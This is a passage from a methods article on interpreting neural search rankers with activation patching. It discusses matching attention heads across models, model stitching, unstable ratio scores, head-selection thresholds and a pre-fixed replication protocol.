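A similar causal effect is stronger evidence that two heads correspond, but they can raise the score equally for different reasons. One may add evidence that the document matches the query, while the other suppresses a later head that lowers the score. Path patching can distinguish them by showing where each head's signal goes. In MiniLM, Lu and colleagues traced the matching signal to heads that spread it across the query tokens. TAS-B's document encoder never receives the query, so none of its heads could have that target. Requiring corresponding heads to have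 the same downstream targets would therefore rule out every pairing between a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder, so the rule needs to be looser, such as "reaches [CLS] through at least one later head".

Pairing heads one to one can also miss matches, because a function that one head performs in the first model may be split across three in the second, each of which will look like a poor match. Comparing groups of heads avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues suggested patching several heads at once as future work, and this would measure a group's joint effect.

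A search for a component's closest match in another model always finds one, even if that model is a random network. Researchers should therefore choose the matches on one set of texts and test them on another.

### Model stitching

Model stitching causally tests whether one model can use another's representations. The researcher runs a document through the lower layers of ranker A, converts the activations with a small added layer, and feeds them into the upper layers of ranker B. Only the added layer is trained. If the combined model ranks nearly as well as B, B's upper layers can use the representations from A's lower layers.

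The test depends on how much the small layer computes. Converting MiniLM's 384-number vectors into MonoBERT-base's 768-number vectors takes a matrix of 294,912 weights, which is enough to learn something about ranking by itself. The test also depends on where the models are joined. After the first layer, the activations still contain nearly the whole text, so B can do the remaining computation itself, whereas after the last layer the matrix only has to pass on A's finished score.

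Stitching ranker B to A's pretrained network, before any training for ranking, is a control that helps show whether the compatibility between A and B comes from that training. Suppose B has an NDCG@10 of 0.52 by itself, 0.50 when stitched to A, and 0.49 when stitched to the pretrained network. Then nearly all the compatibility comes from general language processing. If the last score were 0.30 instead, the two rankers would share something they learned from ranking.

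Stitching works best for two cross-encoders with the same tokeniser. A bi-encoder encodes documents separately from the query, so a cross-encoder's upper layers would lack the query information they need if they were given its document vectors. Stitching also tests whole layers, so it can't show which heads correspond. None of the ranker studies discussed so far has used it.

### Small denominators and wrong signs

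Comparing matched parts between models requires putting their effects on a common scale. The patching score seems to do this by dividing the effect of a patch by the total difference between the two documents, which turns both dot products and logits into fractions, although the score's precision depends on that total difference.

If the scores of the perturbed and baseline documents differ by 2.0, an error of 0.01 in the patched score changes the result by 0.005. If they differ by 0.02, the same error changes it by 0.5. Errors of this size are realistic because, in 16-bit floating point, a score near 100 can change only in steps of 0.0625, more than three times the 0.02 difference. Van Marken and Petcu observed this instability when they appended more and more copies of a word and the score differences shrank.

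Under later guidance, such cases can't be interpreted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the ratio only when its denominator is positive and not too small. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, applies a similar rule to its own ratio for comparing circuits across tasks. If the denominator is degenerate or not positive, the toolkit reports the result as invalid and gives no number.

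How researchers average the scores can matter as much. In this invented example, a head restores about half of the score difference for two documents, and the added word barely changes the third document's score.

| Document | Total difference | Restored by the patch | Patching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Average | 1.007 | 0.52 | 1.33 |

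The average of the three patching scores is 1.33, so the head seems to restore more than the whole difference. Dividing the average effect by the average difference instead gives 0.52 / 1.007 = 0.52. This second method is usually better because documents with tiny differences have little influence on it. The heads in TAS-B that scored above 1 may really restore more than the full difference, but averaging unstable ratios could produce the same result.

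Neither method works when a model breaks the axiom. Suppose a head raises the score by 0.4 in each of two documents, while the extra query word raises the total score by 1.0 in the first and lowers it by 0.8 in the second. The patching scores are 0.4 and −0.5, which average −0.05, so the head appears to do almost nothing. Dividing the head's average effect by the average total change gives 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, which makes its effect look four times too large. Only the raw effect of +0.4 describes the head correctly.

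To compare effects between models, researchers can divide each raw effect by the standard deviation of that model's scores over a query's candidate documents. A gain of 0.8 in a dot product with a standard deviation of 2.0 and a gain of 1.2 in a logit with a standard deviation of 3.0 then both become 0.4. This denominator is the same for every head in a model and can't change sign.

A large effect may also be an artefact of the intervention. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score text for training, cites evidence that some large patching effects occur because the patch pushes activations outside their normal range. The library measures each patched activation's distance from the component's usual values, adjusting for their spread and correlations, and flags distances above 2. If a flagged activation changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference, the library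 labels the effect as probably spurious.

The idea suits rankers, but the threshold has to be chosen carefully. Unless the distance is rescaled, its typical value for normally distributed activations is about the square root of the number of entries, or 8 for a TAS-B head with 64 entries, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost every activation. The 99th percentile of distances in unpatched runs would be safer.

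### How the method changes which heads appear

The standard study of these choices is Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which compares different ways of altering the input and measuring the result. One of their tests used GPT-2 small and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had traced the circuit for this task, so they could check which of its heads each method recovered.

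Researchers altered a sentence either by replacing a name with another or by adding random noise to the name's embedding. They then measured the change in the probability of the right answer. On the same model and task, each method found six of the 13 heads in the main groups, but not the same six. Replacement found three of the four "S-Inhibition" heads and neither of the two heads that detect repeated names. Noise found two of the S-Inhibition heads and one of the heads that detect repeated names.

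Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise, because noise produces inputs unlike any in training. In clean sentences, 0.58 of the attention of the heads that copy the answer was on "Mary", but with noise it was spread more evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), so the noise had disturbed the mechanism as well as removing information. Like replacement, appending a query word to a document inserts a real word, but the resulting text is still unnatural.

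They also advise against using probability as a measure. One head that works against the right answer had an effect of −0.022, too small to reach their detection threshold of −0.027. Replacement had already lowered the answer's probability to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Cross-encoders have the same problem when the probability is near 1, where a rise in the logit from 5 to 7 moves the probability only from 0.993 to 0.999.

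Their preferred measure is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which cancels out the effect of any head that raises both equally. A ranker's score has no such contrast, so a head that reacts to any added noun will look like a detector of query words unless the researcher repeats the patch with an unrelated noun and subtracts its effect.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that gradient-based scores for components vary widely between inputs. Researchers often use such scores in attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from gradients instead of running each one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) says that patching often behaves almost linearly, which makes this estimate possible, but remains sensitive to non-linear effects and design decisions. If a study used exact patching on a small ranker and attribution patching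 on a large one, the change of method alone could explain a difference between their results.

### Which heads count as important?

Studies also draw the line between important and unimportant heads differently.

| Study | Model | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | TAS-B | Heads that stand out in a heat map |
| Lu and colleagues | MiniLM | A rise of more than 30% in the ranking score |
| Vast and colleagues | Three cross-encoders | Top 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% by attribution |
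| Zhang and Nanda | GPT-2 small | More than two standard deviations from the mean effect |

Judging a heat map by eye gives other researchers no rule to follow. A percentage rise is repeatable, but if it is calculated from the raw score, it depends on where zero lies. A logit that goes from 2.0 to 2.6 rises by 30%, and one that goes from 0.2 to 0.8 rises by 300%, though both gained 0.6. The percentage has no clear meaning for a negative logit. A rule that selects the top 1% of components always selects something, even in a model where every component matters equally.

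The choice of rule alone can change how similar two models look. The effects below are invented, and each model's eight heads are already matched to the other's.

| Matched head | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in model A | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Effect in model B | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

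With a threshold of 0.30, the important heads are a, b and c in model A and a, d and e in model B, so the models share one of five heads. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the overlap to four of five. Taking the top four heads of each model gives three of five, and the rule of two standard deviations selects only a in A and only d in B, so they share none. A paper could therefore report between 0% and 80% agreement from the same measurements, depending on how it selects the important heads.

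Publishing the effects of all heads removes the problem. The rank correlation between the two rows here is 0.74, and calculating it requires no threshold. If researchers need a list of heads, they should fix the selection rule in advance and show the overlap under several other rules.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Chen and colleagues named four of TAS-B's 72 heads, and van Marken and Petcu later found three, all among those four. Only four of the 59,640 ways to choose three heads from 72 use just the named heads, so the probability of this overlap under random choice is about 1 in 15,000.

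This rules out luck but few other explanations, because the two studies were not independent. The sum shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it would take stronger evidence to show that the heads track term frequency.

The overlap between the important heads of two separately trained models is meaningless until someone has matched the heads, because "head 0.9" doesn't refer to the same thing in both models. A researcher who matches them after seeing which ones are important could pair the important heads of one model with those of the other and report perfect overlap, even if those heads do different things.

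The calculation is valid again if the matching comes first and uses other data. Suppose it yields 60 pairs, with four important heads in the first model and three in the second. The probability that at least two of the three would match any of the four by chance is 340/34,220, or about 1%. This figure may be too low. If early heads tend to be important in every transformer, depth alone will produce some overlap, so the randomly chosen heads should come from the same layers as the important ones.

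### Do circuits recur in language models?

Research on language models gives some reason to expect the function to recur across models, even if differently numbered heads perform it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for simple tasks during the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities and the types of head that support them emerged after similar amounts of training text at different model sizes. Individual heads sometimes changed roles during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

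These models are from one family and share a design and training data, so the result is closer to a comparison between sizes of one ranker than between a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder. It still suggests comparing algorithms, because a replication based on finding the same heads or circuits of the same size could have failed even where the algorithm was the same.

The CircuitKIT software can find a circuit on each of several tasks and test it on all the other tasks, which gives a table of how well circuits transfer. It can also repeat the search with different seeds and report the rank correlation between the resulting head scores. This correlation is a baseline for judging the correlation between two models. The intervention studies in the CircuitKIT paper used a single seed, and the paper left measuring variation between seeds at scale to future work.

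### Running the comparison with MechIR

MechIR, the patching package by Parry and colleagues, lets researchers apply the same procedure to different ranker designs, including bi-encoders such as TAS-B and cross-encoders such as monoELECTRA. The user writes a short function that alters a document, and the package pairs the original and altered versions, pads them to equal length, runs the patches and plots the results. It can patch whole blocks or individual heads, and it loads test collections through standard IR tools. Path patching was still planned when the paper appeared.

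Parry and colleagues made a small comparison of a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder, neither of which they name. They sampled 1,000 texts across relevance grades from the TREC Deep Learning sets of 2019 and 2020, and added either a random query word or the query word with the highest IDF. In highly relevant texts, the bi-encoder's response was spread across heads, with no single head reacting strongly. In the cross-encoder, several heads reacted consistently, most of them in the final layers.

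If the bi-encoder was TAS-B, this fits poorly with the four heads that stood out in the original study. The queries could explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues kept only those with the largest score changes. Running MechIR on TAS-B with both sets of queries would show whether they do.

Researchers can also measure how diffuse the effects are without matching any heads. One measure is the effective number of heads, (Σ|e|)² / Σe², where e is each head's effect. Four heads with equal effects give 4. Effects of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.4, because one head accounts for 85% of the total. Computing this for both rankers would replace a visual impression from two heat maps with a measurement that has an error margin.

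### A protocol to fix in advance

Most of these problems get worse when researchers make their choices after seeing the results. The following protocol tests whether heads linking repeated words carry the effect of an added query word in the bi-encoders and cross-encoders of the 12-model design. Its thresholds are suggestions that a small pilot on other models could improve.

1. **Matching rule.** On 200 queries, select every head that sends at least 30% of a repeated word's attention to its other copies, and less than 5% to the same positions when other words replace the copies. In cross-encoders, copies in the query count too. Compare the selected heads as a group, without using their numbers or pairing them.
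2. **Effect size.** On 500 other queries, patch the whole group at once. Divide the average score change it restores by the average total change, using only pairs where the added word raises the score by at least 0.1 standard deviations in every model. For all pairs, including those that break the axiom, also report the raw change in standard deviations.
3. **Control.** Repeat the patch with 100 random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer. This matters because patching several components together can have a larger effect than the sum of the separate patches. Zhang and Nanda typically found peaks at least 20% higher when they patched neighbouring layers jointly.
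4. **Uncertainty.** Resample the queries 1,000 times to obtain a 95% interval for each model, and report the three training seeds separately.
5. **Failure criterion.** The finding replicates in a model if the whole interval lies above 0.25 and the group beats at least 95 of the 100 random groups. It fails if the whole interval lies below 0.25, if the group does no better than the random groups' average, or if no head meets the matching rule. Anything else is inconclusive. A ranker type passes only if all three of its seeds do.

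If the group restores 0.46 of the effect in one model, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.52, and this is more than any of 99 random groups restores, the finding replicates in that model. If the group restores only 0.12 in a second model, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.17, the replication fails. A result of 0.31 in a third model, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.40, is inconclusive. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many queries.
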